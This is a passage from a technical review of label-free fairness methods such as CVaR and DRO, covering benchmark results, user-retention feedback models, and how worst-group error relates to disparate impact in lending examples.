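| Average | 59.9 | 57.8 | 64.5 | 64.3 |

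CVaR's lower average comes from MultiNLI and MIMICNotes, where it scored 18 and 15 points below ordinary training. On the other ten data sets, it scored just under one point higher on average. Its largest gains were on CheXpert and Waterbirds, but the 6.4-point gain on Waterbirds is uncertain because ordinary training's result varied by nearly 5 points between seeds.

The column for DRO over classes shows group DRO without demographic labels, which *Change is Hard* withheld. The method instead treated each class as a group, so it used no information that CVaR lacked. It reached 68.3% on CelebA, while class resampling, which draws equally from every class during training, reached 74.1%. On CheXpert, both methods beat CVaR by 24 points. Much of what looks like poor treatment of a hidden group in these data sets is poor treatment of a rare class, and balancing the classes is a simpler remedy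 than CVaR.

The comparison also includes Just Train Twice, which trains one model in the ordinary way and then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Like CVaR, it uses a model's errors as a guide to which examples need more weight. Its average worst-group accuracy was 60.1%, almost the same as ordinary training. It beat CVaR on seven data sets but did much worse on CelebA (48.3%) and CivilComments (51.0%).

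How much robust methods helped depended on why a group was hard to classify. They helped when a class was rare or when a feature was misleadingly linked to a class, as water backgrounds are in Waterbirds. They helped little when a group was simply underrepresented, and not at all when it was missing from the training data. In a separate experiment, balancing the training of only the network's final classifier raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points for misleading features and 11.9 for rare classes, but did not change it for underrepresented groups. Minority accents in speech recognition, Hashimoto and colleagues' leading example, may be a case of underrepresentation.

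The rule for choosing a model mattered more than most differences between training methods. On six of the data sets, choosing by worst-class accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points lower than always picking the best model, while choosing by overall accuracy gave one 15.0 points lower. On CheXpert the gaps were 0.4 and 30.9 points.

### CVaR with α set to the smallest group's share

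Li, Yao and colleagues tested CVaR on Adult, Law School (predicting who passes the bar exam), COMPAS and CelebA, following the theory by setting α to the smallest group's share. They compared it with χ²-DRO and with two methods that weight training examples less abruptly.

Blind Pareto Fairness addresses a weakness of CVaR, which does not depend on losses outside the tail. Suppose two classifiers both have a loss of 2.0 on the worst-off 20% of people, but one has a loss of 0.3 on everyone else and the other only 0.1. CVaR at 20% is 2.0 for both, so minimising it does not favour the second. Blind Pareto Fairness counts these other losses by keeping a small minimum weight on every example. An adversary repeatedly shifts the remaining weight towards examples with high losses, subject to a minimum group size, and the classifier minimises the weighted loss.

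Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups*, give a formula that expresses nearly the same aim:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + \varepsilon\,E[L]$$

This objective is CVaR at ε = 0 and the ordinary average at ε = 1. A small positive ε makes it close to the objective of Blind Pareto Fairness, which the same five researchers introduced in 2021. With ε = 0.1, the two classifiers in the example score 1.86 and 1.85, so the second is now better by this measure.

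Li, Yao and colleagues' own method, intrinsic reweighting, looks at gradients instead of only at losses. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of example *i*'s loss, and let $g_{\text{tail}}$ be the average gradient of the α share of examples with the highest losses. The weight on example *i* is proportional to

$$\max\{0,\; g_{\text{tail}}\cdot g_i\}$$

The product is positive when a small training step that lowers the loss on example *i* also lowers the average loss in the tail. A low-loss example can therefore get some weight if learning from it helps the tail, while a high-loss example gets none if learning from it would make the rest of the tail worse. The method still needs α to define the tail and must compute a separate gradient for every example.

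The next table gives overall accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent, averaged over ten runs. The groups combine gender with race, except on CelebA, where they combine gender with age. Minimax Pareto Fairness, in the last row, uses the group labels in training.

| Method | Adult, α = 4.8% | Law School, α = 2.7% | COMPAS, α = 9.5% | CelebA, α = 7.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| χ²-DRO | 76.3 / 69.7 | 79.9 / 56.1 | 54.9 / 47.7 | 52.2 / 45.9 |
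| CVaR | 75.1 / 69.9 | 75.0 / 57.1 | 53.4 / 48.8 | 69.0 / 64.8 |
| Blind Pareto Fairness | 82.1 / 76.9 | 87.0 / 75.9 | 59.9 / 56.4 | 92.9 / 90.3 |
| Intrinsic reweighting | 84.4 / 79.8 | 87.2 / 77.4 | 66.3 / 64.6 | 92.4 / 91.1 |
| Minimax Pareto Fairness | 85.3 / 81.2 | 88.3 / 78.7 | 66.4 / 63.9 | 92.9 / 91.6 |

CVaR performed much worse than both gentler methods on every data set, and it did not narrow the gap between overall and worst-group accuracy. On the Law School data set, that gap was 18 points for CVaR and 11 for Blind Pareto Fairness.

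Li, Yao and colleagues did not include ordinary training, so their results cannot show directly whether CVaR did worse. Other evidence suggests that it did. Li, Yao and colleagues report about four low earners for every high earner in Adult, so predicting a low income for everyone would be more accurate than their CVaR classifier. On COMPAS, Barrainkua and colleagues found an overall accuracy of 58.6% for Blind Pareto Fairness, close to the 59.9% that Li, Yao and colleagues reported, and 66.9% for logistic regression. Logistic regression also had higher worst-group accuracy than Blind Pareto Fairness in eight of the ten detailed census comparisons.

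The choice of α probably explains most of CVaR's failure. Adult, Law School and COMPAS each have two classes, and every method in the table had an error rate above α on all three. Even Minimax Pareto Fairness misclassified 15% of people in Adult, where α was 4.8%. The fraction α of people with the highest losses were therefore all misclassified, so on the test data none of these classifiers could have had a lower CVaR of cross-entropy than one that gives each class a probability of 50% for everyone.

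Papadaki and colleagues saw the same effect when they measured tail losses in federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The datasets included hospital records for predicting deaths and census data for predicting employment. For small α, a classifier that gave every class the same probability had a lower loss on the worst-off share than the trained models. Models trained with Blind Pareto Fairness, χ²-DRO and the paper's own objective had similar losses on that share, although χ²-DRO sometimes had a higher average loss.

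The ranking also depended on how success was measured. Li, Yao and colleagues compared cross-entropy losses on Adult and found that CVaR and χ²-DRO each had nearly the same loss on the worst group as on everyone else, but a higher average loss than intrinsic reweighting. Blind Pareto Fairness classified more people correctly than χ²-DRO, even though its average loss was higher and its losses on some misclassified people were very high. It seems to have gained accuracy by allowing the confident mistakes that CVaR training is meant to prevent.

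The published discussion of this experiment describes χ²-DRO as having the smallest accuracy gap on Adult, but it has the largest in the reported averages. The general pattern for CVaR does not depend on that claim and also appears in the F1 score, which penalises a classifier for missing the rarer class. CVaR's F1 score on Adult was 0.40 overall and 0.22 for the worst group, compared with 0.57 and 0.50 for intrinsic reweighting.

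### Fairness without harm

A method can raise the lowest group's accuracy by a little while making every other group much worse off. Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, start from a standard that rules this out. It applies to systems that give each group its own classifier. Let $R_k(h)$ be the error rate of classifier *h* in group *k*, let $h_k$ be that group's classifier, and let $h_0$ be a single classifier that ordinary training fits to everyone. The standard has two conditions:

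$$R_k(h_k)\le R_k(h_0), \qquad R_k(h_k)\le R_k(h_j)\ \text{ for every other group } j$$

The first criterion is that no group does worse than it would under ordinary training, and the second is that no group would prefer another group's classifier to its own.

Cai and colleagues train one network to divide people into groups by their features, so the groups don't have to be known in advance. At the same time, they train a logistic regression for each group. With two groups, this was more accurate than a single logistic regression on all five data sets. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.4% on Adult, from 63.8% to 65.7% on COMPAS arrests and from 70.7% to 74.2% on German credit. The standard covers only the groups that the network finds, so a racial group spread across both could still end up worse off.

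They did not test CVaR or χ²-DRO, but their first condition can be used to check both. CVaR violated it on MultiNLI in *Change is Hard*. Every group had at least 66.4% accuracy under ordinary training, but one group had only 48.2% under CVaR, a loss of at least 18 points. The same reasoning applies to MIMICNotes. Worst-group accuracy fell in both cases, so CVaR did not sacrifice the majority to help the worst-off group.

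### Why the results disagree

Worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends heavily on how the groups are defined. Li, Yao and colleagues report worst-group accuracies above 90% on its hair-colour task, while the best figure in the table from *Change is Hard* is 74.1%. Li, Yao and colleagues divided people by gender and age, so their smallest group made up 7.2% of the images. *Change is Hard* combined gender with hair colour, so blond men, who made up 0.9%, were a separate group. A classifier can fail on most blond men and still be right about nearly all men, so grouping by gender and age can hide that failure.

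The choice of α can matter just as much. On COMPAS, CVaR reached an overall accuracy of 53.4% with α at 9.5%, but 68.5% in Zhai and colleagues' tests with α at 50%. The two studies used different groups and models, but because the error rate on COMPAS is high, changing α from 9.5% to 50% would probably make a large difference. Researchers may therefore find that CVaR fails when they set α by the theory but does little harm when they search for the best value.

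Studies also tune the methods differently. On CelebA, CVaR beat ordinary training by 12.5 points when Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings and the final model. The margin was 2.6 points when *Change is Hard* used only class labels to make these choices. On COMPAS, DORO reached an accuracy of 69.4% when Zhai and colleagues tuned it, but about 60% at best when Li, Yao and colleagues ran it with default settings.

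Model size may explain why CVaR has such different effects on tabular and image data. A small model cannot fit every row of a census table, so CVaR can push its predictions towards a probability of 50%. If a large image network already fits its training examples, CVaR has little to change. This would explain the small differences on several image data sets, but not the 18-point loss on MultiNLI.

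*Change is Hard* found that worst-group performance rose consistently when networks had first trained on larger and more varied image collections. A gain from CVaR on a weakly pretrained network might shrink on a newer, better pretrained one, because ordinary training would already perform better on the worst group.

### What a fair test would need

A convincing test would compare CVaR with both ordinary training and class resampling, using the same model and number of tuning attempts. Without the resampling comparison, a gain on a rare class could be mistaken for protection of a hidden group. The test should also include a classifier that gives every class equal probability. If that classifier scores better on CVaR at the chosen α, the researcher knows before training that α is too small.

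The researchers would fix the groups in advance and use the group labels only for the final evaluation. They could also report a second result, with settings chosen using the group labels, to show what CVaR could achieve with better tuning. Comparing the two would show how much of the gain an organisation without labels could expect. Reporting results for a range of α would show whether the gain depends on a lucky choice of α.

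The test data needs enough people from the smallest group to measure its accuracy reliably. If that accuracy is about 75%, measuring it to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 290 people, and the smallest groups in many of the census comparisons had far fewer. Several runs on different splits would then show how much the results of training vary.

Comparisons should report more than worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, the fraction of a class's predictions that are correct. A model that finds more sick patients in a neglected group may also raise more false alarms. Reporting every group's losses, false positives and false negatives would reveal this and show whether a smaller gap came from helping the worst-off group or from harming the others. Training a separate model on each group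 would help show how much improvement the available features allow.

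## A simulation and a user study of repeated retraining

The benchmark comparisons train a classifier once, on a fixed set of people. When a company keeps retraining a product on its own users, though, people who get poor service may leave, and the next version then learns only from those who stayed. Hashimoto and colleagues studied this feedback in 2018 with a mathematical model, a simulation and a user study.

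The simulation and the user study used χ²-DRO rather than CVaR for training, so they are only indirect evidence about CVaR. χ²-DRO squares each loss's excess over the threshold, so it gives the highest losses more weight than CVaR does and can produce a different classifier. The theorem about group sizes does carry over to CVaR, because it requires only an upper bound on the worst-group loss, and at shares up to one half CVaR is at least as tight a bound as χ²-DRO.

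### How departures change the training data

The model runs in rounds. In round *t*, group *g* has $N_g^{(t)}$ users with an average loss of $L_g$. A fraction ν($L_g$) of them stay, and $b_g$ new users join:

$$N_g^{(t+1)} = \nu(L_g)\,N_g^{(t)} + b_g$$

The fraction of users who stay each round, ν, falls as their loss rises. The company then retrains on its current users. If a group's loss stays constant, its size settles at $b_g/(1-\nu)$, where $b_g$ is the number of new users who join the group each round. With 1,000 new users per round, the group settles at 5,000 users if 80% stay and 2,000 if 50% stay.

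In a fair balance, all groups have the same loss and their sizes no longer change. Ordinary training can make such a balance unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, it gets more weight in training, its loss falls, and more of its members stay. For *K* equally large groups with the same loss *L*, and a strongly convex loss function, Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the balance is unstable if

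$$\nu(L) + |\nu'(L)|\,\frac{\rho}{K} > 1$$

Here ν′ is the slope of the retention function, and ρ measures how strongly retraining shifts loss from one group to another when the mix of users changes. The first term is the part of an imbalance that persists because users stay, and the second is the part that retraining adds.

### Estimating one number for two groups

Suppose everyone in one group has the value 1, everyone in the other has −1, and the model must predict a single number θ for all of them. The loss L is the squared difference between θ and a person's value, so ordinary training predicts the mean. When the groups are the same size, θ is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. If a fraction $e^{-L}$ of each group stays each round, 37% of each group stays. If 1,000 people also join each group per round, both groups settle at 1,582 users.

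Suppose chance makes the sizes 1,632 and 1,532. The mean moves to 0.03, which lowers the larger group's loss to 0.94 and raises the smaller group's to 1.06. Retention becomes 39.1% and 34.5%, and the next sizes are 1,639 and 1,529, so the difference grows from 100 to 110. In the formula, ρ is 4 and *K* is 2, so the left side is 0.368 + 0.736 ≈ 1.10, which matches the 10% growth.

The prediction eventually approaches the larger group's value. That group's loss goes to zero, so almost nobody leaves it and it keeps growing by about 1,000 users per round. The smaller group's loss approaches 4, so under 2% of its members stay and the group consists almost entirely of new arrivals. It never disappears, but its share of users goes to zero.

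The result depends on how people respond to bad service. If retention is $e^{-2L}$ instead, the left side of the formula is 0.68 and the fair balance is stable. Few users then stay for another round, so the equal numbers of arrivals keep the groups nearly equal. If the loss is the distance rather than the squared distance, no retention function makes the balance stable, because ordinary training jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the sizes differ.

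Minimising the worst-group loss keeps θ at 0 whatever the mix of the two groups. Each group retains 37% of its users, so a difference of 100 users shrinks to 37 in one round. Minimising CVaR also keeps θ at 0 as long as the smaller group's share is at least α/2, because the smaller group then fills at least half of the tail, and moving θ towards the larger group raises the smaller group's loss by more than it lowers the larger group's.

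The fair balance is stable but has only 3,164 users in total, while under ordinary training the user base keeps growing because the majority gets almost perfect predictions. A company that cared only about its number of users would therefore prefer the unfair outcome.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar two-value example in which θ keeps alternating between 0.2 and −0.2 under repeated χ²-DRO. However, each update in the example trains against the distribution that was worst for the previous model. Exact χ²-DRO minimises the worst case for the new model, which gives θ = 0 in every round. Engineers who alternate between reweighting the data and retraining could still see this oscillation.

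### A floor under each group's share

Hashimoto and colleagues also proved that a low enough worst-group loss keeps every group's share of users above a floor α. The theorem assumes that each group starts above the floor and makes up a share $s_g$ of new arrivals that is also above it. It also assumes that less than a fraction $\nu_{\max}$ of any group stays each round, and that the total number of users is at most one round's arrivals divided by $1-\nu_{\max}$. A group then remains above the floor if

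$$\nu(L_g) \;\ge\; 1-(1-\nu_{\max})\,\frac{s_g}{\alpha}$$

If the floor is 20%, the maximum retention is 90%, and a group makes up half of the arrivals, that group must retain at least 75% of its members. If users leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate, the group's error rate can be at most 25%.

Without group labels, the company would have to check this limit using CVaR or χ²-DRO, and the check fails under the zero-one loss. Less than 90% of any group stays, so every group's error rate, and therefore the overall error rate, is above 10%. CVaR at 20% is then above 50%, which is twice the limit. With this retention rule, the check also fails for other numbers, unless departures are so frequent that no classifier could push a group below the floor. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledged that their condition is hard to verify in practice and turned to experiments.

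### The simulation

The simulated data came from two groups, each a Gaussian cloud of points in the plane with two classes. A horizontal line separated the classes well in both groups, but the best line for either group alone classified only 50% of the other group correctly. Each group began with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and users left at a rate equal to their group's error rate.

In each round, Hashimoto and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, either in the ordinary way or with χ²-DRO. They fixed the DRO threshold at 0.95, the best value for a minimum share of 20%. At that threshold, an example has no effect on training if the model assigns its correct class a probability above 39%.

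Ordinary training began with similar, high accuracy for both groups. Random fluctuations then made one group slightly smaller, and in most of the ten runs that group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Under χ²-DRO, the smaller group's accuracy stayed at about 80%. When the minority made up only 1% of the data, its accuracy under χ²-DRO was still about 75%. The theory doesn't explain the result for the 1% minority, because a guarantee set for groups that make up 20% of the data allows a group of 1% to have an average loss up to 20 times the CVaR.

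The data suited the method because a single line could classify both groups well and no labels were wrong, so the highest losses came from a real minority. The simulation therefore shows that ordinary training can turn a fair classifier into an unfair one and that χ²-DRO can prevent this, but it doesn't show how often either happens with real data.

A second simulation placed three groups at the corners of a triangle and estimated one central point for all of them. Ordinary training was stable only at the corners, where one group dominated. With χ²-DRO, the only stable state had three groups of equal size.

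### The autocomplete study

For the user study, Hashimoto and colleagues built ten systems that suggest the next word as someone types. Each was a bigram model, which predicts a word from the one before it, trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Earlier researchers had sorted the tweets into these dialects by estimating each author's group. The share in African-American English was 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%, and for each mix the team trained one system with ordinary training and one with χ²-DRO.

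The study had places for 1,000 crowdworkers, 50 for each combination of system and dialect. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect on an on-screen keyboard, with suggestions from one system. In a survey afterwards, workers rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and answered whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. A "yes" counted as staying.

The study measured only these answers. Hashimoto and colleagues considered a full online experiment too expensive, so they did not retrain a system on the workers who said they would stay. Instead, they fitted curves for satisfaction and retention at every mix of dialects and put them into the retention model. In the simulation, median satisfaction for African-American English rose from 3.7 under ordinary training to 4.0 under χ²-DRO, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for Standard-American English. If new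 users arrived at a constant rate, the rise in retention would double the long-run size of the African-American English group.

The evidence for real minority users is weaker than it appears from these figures. Workers received a dialect at random and did not necessarily belong to the community that speaks it. Someone copying unfamiliar slang may value suggestions for different reasons than someone who writes that way every day. Saying "yes" after ten tweets also differs from returning to a product for months.

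The satisfaction score is also ambiguous. According to the paper's text, it comes from a question about how happy workers were with the paid task, but according to a figure caption, it comes from one about the suggestions themselves. With 50 workers, a retention rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The fitted curves reduce this uncertainty by pooling the five mixes, but this requires assuming that satisfaction and retention change in only one direction as a dialect's share grows, which builds part of the feedback into the simulation.

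### Later tests of the feedback

DRO gave no benefit in a later simulation of departing users, reported in *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2023). At the start, 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority used the system. In one version, a single wrong prediction usually made a user leave, and in the other it took several. The table gives the percentage of the minority still taking part at the end. Worst-group training uses group labels. The last column shows the paper's own method, which plans ahead using a model of how users respond.

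| Data and departure rule | Ordinary training | Worst-group training | DRO | Planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, one mistake | 32.3 | 22.4 | 27.5 | 92.0 |
| Adult, one mistake | 29.2 | 25.2 | 29.1 | 31.8 |
| Adult, several mistakes | 36.3 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| COMPAS, one mistake | 27.1 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 27.4 |
| COMPAS, several mistakes | 31.6 | 29.8 | 7.5 | 31.7 |

DRO ended below ordinary training in all five comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in one. Worst-group training also ended below ordinary training, so missing labels cannot fully explain the result. On COMPAS with the one-mistake rule, DRO cut the gap in participation from 52 points to 15, but only because the majority group left as well. About 34% of that group remained, compared with 79% under ordinary training.

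Two differences from the 2018 model may explain the conflict. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, more new users join when there are more existing users, so early losses compound, whereas the 2018 model has a steady stream of arrivals that gives every group a chance to recover. Chen and colleagues also set the DRO radius from the fraction of each group taking part, rather than from the group's share of all users.

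DRO helped a minority in a simulation where people changed their features in response to the classifier instead of leaving. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, retrained a classifier 30 times on artificial data with an 80% majority and a 20% minority. Minority accuracy was 66–67% with DRO and 54% with ordinary training. DRO lowered majority accuracy from about 90% to 69–74%, and overall accuracy from about 84% to 68–73%.

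All of these methods depend on knowing why people leave. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, analysed nearly the same retention model with known groups. If people leave because of errors, equalising the groups' losses keeps their relative sizes steady, while equalising selection rates or false positive rates can still drive one group out. But loan applicants may leave because the bank rejects them, whether or not the rejection was correct, and limiting their losses with CVaR would not address that.

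More recent theory suggests that instability is common under ideal conditions but not inevitable. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) assumed that groups with higher accuracy grow at the expense of the others. They proved that if each retraining produces the most accurate classifier for the current population, only one group survives at any stable point. The best achievable accuracy is a convex function of the groups' shares, so its peaks are at populations with a single group.

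Surrogate losses, limited data and memorised labels can each break this pattern. In a test on handwritten digits with 20% label noise in each group's main classes, a neural network had a stable point at which both groups remained. Saig and Rosenfeld also showed how to stabilise a chosen mix by training against the current imbalance. If the target is 50/50 and the population is 60/40, the company trains as if the population were 40/60. This method requires group labels. Saig and Rosenfeld did not test CVaR or DRO.

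Departures may also do less harm when users can switch to another provider. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) studies groups that choose between providers, each of which retrains on the users it attracts. Providers can specialise in different groups, and the resulting lower losses may outweigh the harm of segregation. But *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) cites work showing that competing predictors can each serve the general population worse than a single predictor would.

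A limited search of research papers found no 2025 or 2026 test of CVaR or χ²-DRO in simulations where users leave, and no study from any year that measured departures from a deployed system under either method. A study of a deployed system would have to run for a long time. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) explains that companies usually test a new algorithm on live users soon after developing it, while the user base is still adjusting, so the results can differ greatly from those at steady state. In Hashimoto and colleagues' simulation, a trial that ended before round 300 would have missed most of the harm from ordinary training.

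## Whether lower worst-group error reduces disparate impact

Suppose the error-free classifier from the earlier example is applied to 100 loan applicants in each group. In the first group 60 are qualified, meaning that they would repay, and in the second 30 are. The classifier's CVaR is 0 at every share, but its selection-rate ratio is 0.5, which fails the four-fifths rule. If the bank also approves 30 unqualified applicants from the second group, the ratio rises to 1, but the second group's error rate rises to 30% and CVaR at a share of 50% rises to 0.3.

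In this example, the bank can pass the four-fifths test only if its worst-group error is at least 10%. At 10%, it can wrongly reject 10 people from the first group and wrongly approve 10 from the second, so it approves 50 and 40, a ratio of 0.8. If it is wrong about at most 5% of each group, the ratio can be no higher than 35/55, or 0.64. Reducing the worst-group error from 10% to 5% therefore makes the disparate impact worse.

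### How error limits the gap in selection rates

A low error rate keeps a group's selection rate close to the share of its members who are qualified. For group *g*, let $q_g$ be the qualified share, $s_g$ the selection rate and $e_g$ the error rate. Let $a_g$ and $r_g$ be the fractions of the whole group that the classifier wrongly approves and wrongly rejects. Then

$$s_g = q_g + a_g - r_g, \qquad e_g = a_g + r_g$$

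Neither fraction can be negative, so $s_g$ differs from $q_g$ by at most $e_g$. If *E* is the worst-group error, it follows that for two groups

$$|s_1-s_2| \;\le\; |q_1-q_2| + e_1 + e_2 \;\le\; |q_1-q_2| + 2E$$

By the same reasoning, the selection gap is at least $|q_1-q_2| - 2E$. With qualified shares of 60% and 30% and a worst-group error of 5%, the gap is between 20 and 40 percentage points. Lowering the error narrows this range around the 30-point difference in qualified shares, so it cannot eliminate the gap.

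The zero-one loss adds wrongful approvals to wrongful rejections, while the selection rate depends on the difference between them. In the earlier loan example, 80 mistakes about minority applicants could therefore produce a disparate impact ratio of either 1 or 0.2.

The bound is most useful when the groups' qualified shares are close. If half of each group is qualified, the ratio is at least (0.5 − *E*)/(0.5 + *E*), which is at least 0.8 when *E* is at most about 5.6%. If only 5% of each group is qualified, *E* must be below about 0.6% to guarantee the same ratio.

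Without group labels, the bank knows only its overall error rate *e*. If the two groups don't overlap and each makes up at least a share α of applicants, then $e_1+e_2$ is at most *e*/α, because each mistake falls in only one group. When *e* is at most α, *e*/α equals the CVaR of the zero-one loss, so the selection gap is at most the gap in qualified shares plus CVaR. With half of each group qualified and α at 20%, the bound guarantees a selection ratio of at least 0.8 only if the overall error rate is 2% or less. On the COMPAS reoffending data, a classifier trained the ordinary way is wrong about roughly 31% of defendants, and at the same α the bound doesn't rule out a selection gap of any size.

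The labels also have to be right. Suppose half of each group would do a job well, but prejudiced managers gave bad ratings to two fifths of the good workers in the second group. The recorded qualified shares are then 50% and 30%. A classifier that reproduces these ratings perfectly has no measured error and a selection ratio of 0.6, and no version of CVaR computed from the ratings would reveal the problem. If a fraction $m_g$ of a group's labels are wrong, the group's selection rate can differ from its true qualified share by as much as $e_g + m_g$. Lenders also lack repayment labels for the people they rejected.

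### CVaR among qualified people

A bank that worries mainly about wrongful rejections can compute CVaR over qualified applicants alone. The loss is then 1 for a qualified person whom the classifier rejects, and a group's average loss is 1 minus its true positive rate. If the classifier rejects a fraction *f* of all qualified people, then

$$\text{gap in true positive rates} \;\le\; \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L \mid \text{qualified}) = \min\{1,\, f/\alpha\}$$

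for any two groups that each make up at least a share α of the qualified people. The bound holds because every such group's true positive rate lies between 1 − CVaR and 1. In the opening example, the second group supplies 30 of the 90 qualified applicants. If the bank wrongly rejects 5% of the 90, the two true positive rates differ by at most 15 points.

This version targets equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates but not equal selection rates. The perfect classifier satisfies equal opportunity and still has a selection ratio of 0.5. The bank must limit wrongful approvals separately, because approving everyone reduces CVaR among qualified applicants to zero.

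When CVaR is computed only over qualified people, α can be no larger than the minority's share of that group, which may be much smaller than its share of applicants. If a minority makes up 20% of applicants, and 10% of the minority and 40% of the majority are qualified, the minority is only about 6% of the qualified people. Under the zero-one loss, CVaR again depends only on the overall error rate when classifiers are deterministic, so the classifier with the lowest CVaR among qualified people is one that wrongly rejects the fewest of them, regardless of which group they belong to.

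Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, say that group DRO has no natural counterpart for equal opportunity. Giving a group more weight increases the weight of its qualified and unqualified members together. This happens when groups are defined by race or sex alone, but treating qualified and unqualified members as separate groups avoids it, much as Sagawa and colleagues did when they combined hair colour with gender in CelebA.

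Equal selection rates and equal opportunity can also conflict. A group's selection rate is its qualified share times its true positive rate, plus its unqualified share times its false positive rate. Suppose that in the opening example the true positive rates are 90% and 80% and both false positive rates are 10%, so the bank selects 58% of the first group and 31% of the second. It could equalise selection at 44% by being stricter with the first group (true and false positive rates of 70% and 5%) and more lenient with the second (90% and 24%). The first group's true positive rate would then be 20 points lower than the second's, instead of 10 points higher.

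Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, observed such reversals in experiments. They trained classifiers to withstand small malicious changes to the input features, a different kind of worst case from CVaR's, while limiting the selection gap. One representative limit cut the gap by about half in both reported comparisons. But as they tightened the limit, the average difference in true positive rates changed sign in all eight combinations of model and attack.

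### Evidence from trained classifiers

A limited search found no test of how minimising the CVaR of a classifier's losses changes its selection rates, but it did find three sets of experiments that measured true or false positive rates. In Williamson and Menon's experiments, the equal opportunity gap between men and women on the Adult dataset narrowed as α fell. The other two sets tested detectors of deepfakes, which are realistic images or videos in which software has replaced a person's likeness. Results on selection rates may exist in that field, because its evaluations include a measure of how they differ between groups. *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection* (2026), for instance, lists the difference between groups in how often a detector flags their images or videos as fake, whether or not they are.

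For people in genuine videos, the favourable decision is "real", so a gap between groups in false positive rates (how often the detector flags genuine material as fake) is an equal opportunity gap.

In *Improving Fairness in Deepfake Detection*, Ju, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained detectors with individual-level CVaR, without group labels. The table gives their results by race for Xception, a standard image network, on four data sets. The false positive gap is the largest difference in false positive rate between any two racial groups, in percentage points. The combined deviation is the sum, over all groups, of each group's differences from the overall false positive and true positive rates.

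| Data set | False positive gap, ordinary | False positive gap, CVaR | Combined deviation, ordinary | Combined deviation, CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 13.09 | 8.23 | 21.00 | 11.49 |
| Celeb-DF | 3.31 | 1.20 | 26.06 | 28.56 |
| DFD | 7.35 | 6.08 | 7.72 | 7.05 |
| DFDC | 4.02 | 4.50 | 38.84 | 46.56 |

The false positive gap fell on three of the four datasets, but the combined deviation rose on two. It also rose on those two with a second version of the method, which uses group labels and applies CVaR within each group and then across groups. On Celeb-DF, the version without group labels cut the overall false positive rate from 13.0% to 2.4%, but the share of fakes it caught also fell, from 95.8% to 87.4%. The gap there shrank partly because the detector flagged fewer images overall.

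In tests of four other networks on FaceForensics++, the gap between men and women narrowed for all four, but the racial gap widened slightly for two. The results also vary a good deal between runs. Over five runs with Xception, the largest gap in false positive rates among eight groups defined by race and sex averaged 24.0 points under ordinary training (standard deviation 9.0) and 13.8 under CVaR (standard deviation 11.9).

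I would discount these gains further for tuning, were they the only evidence.

Ju and colleagues chose, from five values of α, the one that gave the smallest differences in false positives between groups on validation data, as long as the detector's ranking quality did not fall by more than 5%. This requires group labels, and it selects directly for one of the measures they report.

In *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, Brown and Russell (2026) tested the same label-free method as a baseline for their own method. On OpenForensics, a collection of real and forged faces, they compared 14 groups defined by sex and seven ethnic categories, which another classifier had predicted from the images. With the Xception network, CVaR cut the false positive gap from 5.3 to 2.1 percentage points and the true positive gap from 15.4 to 13.1. Overall accuracy rose from 94.9% to 97.1%,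 and none of the 14 groups became less accurate. A smaller network, MobileNetV3, showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence that CVaR can reduce differences in treatment among people with the same true label, since Brown and Russell had no stake in the method.

The improvement did not carry over reliably to a kind of forgery missing from the training data. With Xception, the sum of the two gaps grew from 58 to 75 points, and worst-group accuracy fell from 31% to 25%. With MobileNetV3, the sum shrank from 107 to 22 points, but that detector ranked fakes above genuine videos only 51% of the time, which is close to chance.

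Other risk measures and DRO variants have had some success when they use group labels. On the Adult dataset, Dentcheva and Tian tested whether true positive rates for men and women differed by more than chance would explain. The rates differed by that much in 76% of runs with an ordinary support vector machine and in 8% with their method, which uses upper semideviation instead of CVaR. For race, the figure fell from 54% to 10%.

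Taturyan and colleagues tested a DRO variant on selection rates themselves. If a classifier selects 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. A classifier with no selection gap has the same overall rate whatever the mix of groups. Their variant, which combines DRO over the mix of groups with a penalty for unequal selection, kept the overall rate nearly constant. On COMPAS, however, its most equal version gave everyone the same prediction. The method also needs group labels and an explicit penalty, as do the constraints on scores that Suh and Uryasev used to equalise the share of each race above a threshold. Neither result suggests that minimising CVaR of the losses would equalise selection by itself.

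### Making the better-off group worse off

A bank can pass the four-fifths test without approving any more people. In the opening example, it could reject 23 of the 60 qualified applicants in the first group. It would then approve 37 people in that group and 30 in the second, for a ratio of 0.81. Nobody in the second group gains, and 23 people who would have repaid are denied loans. Philosophers and fairness researchers call this levelling down.

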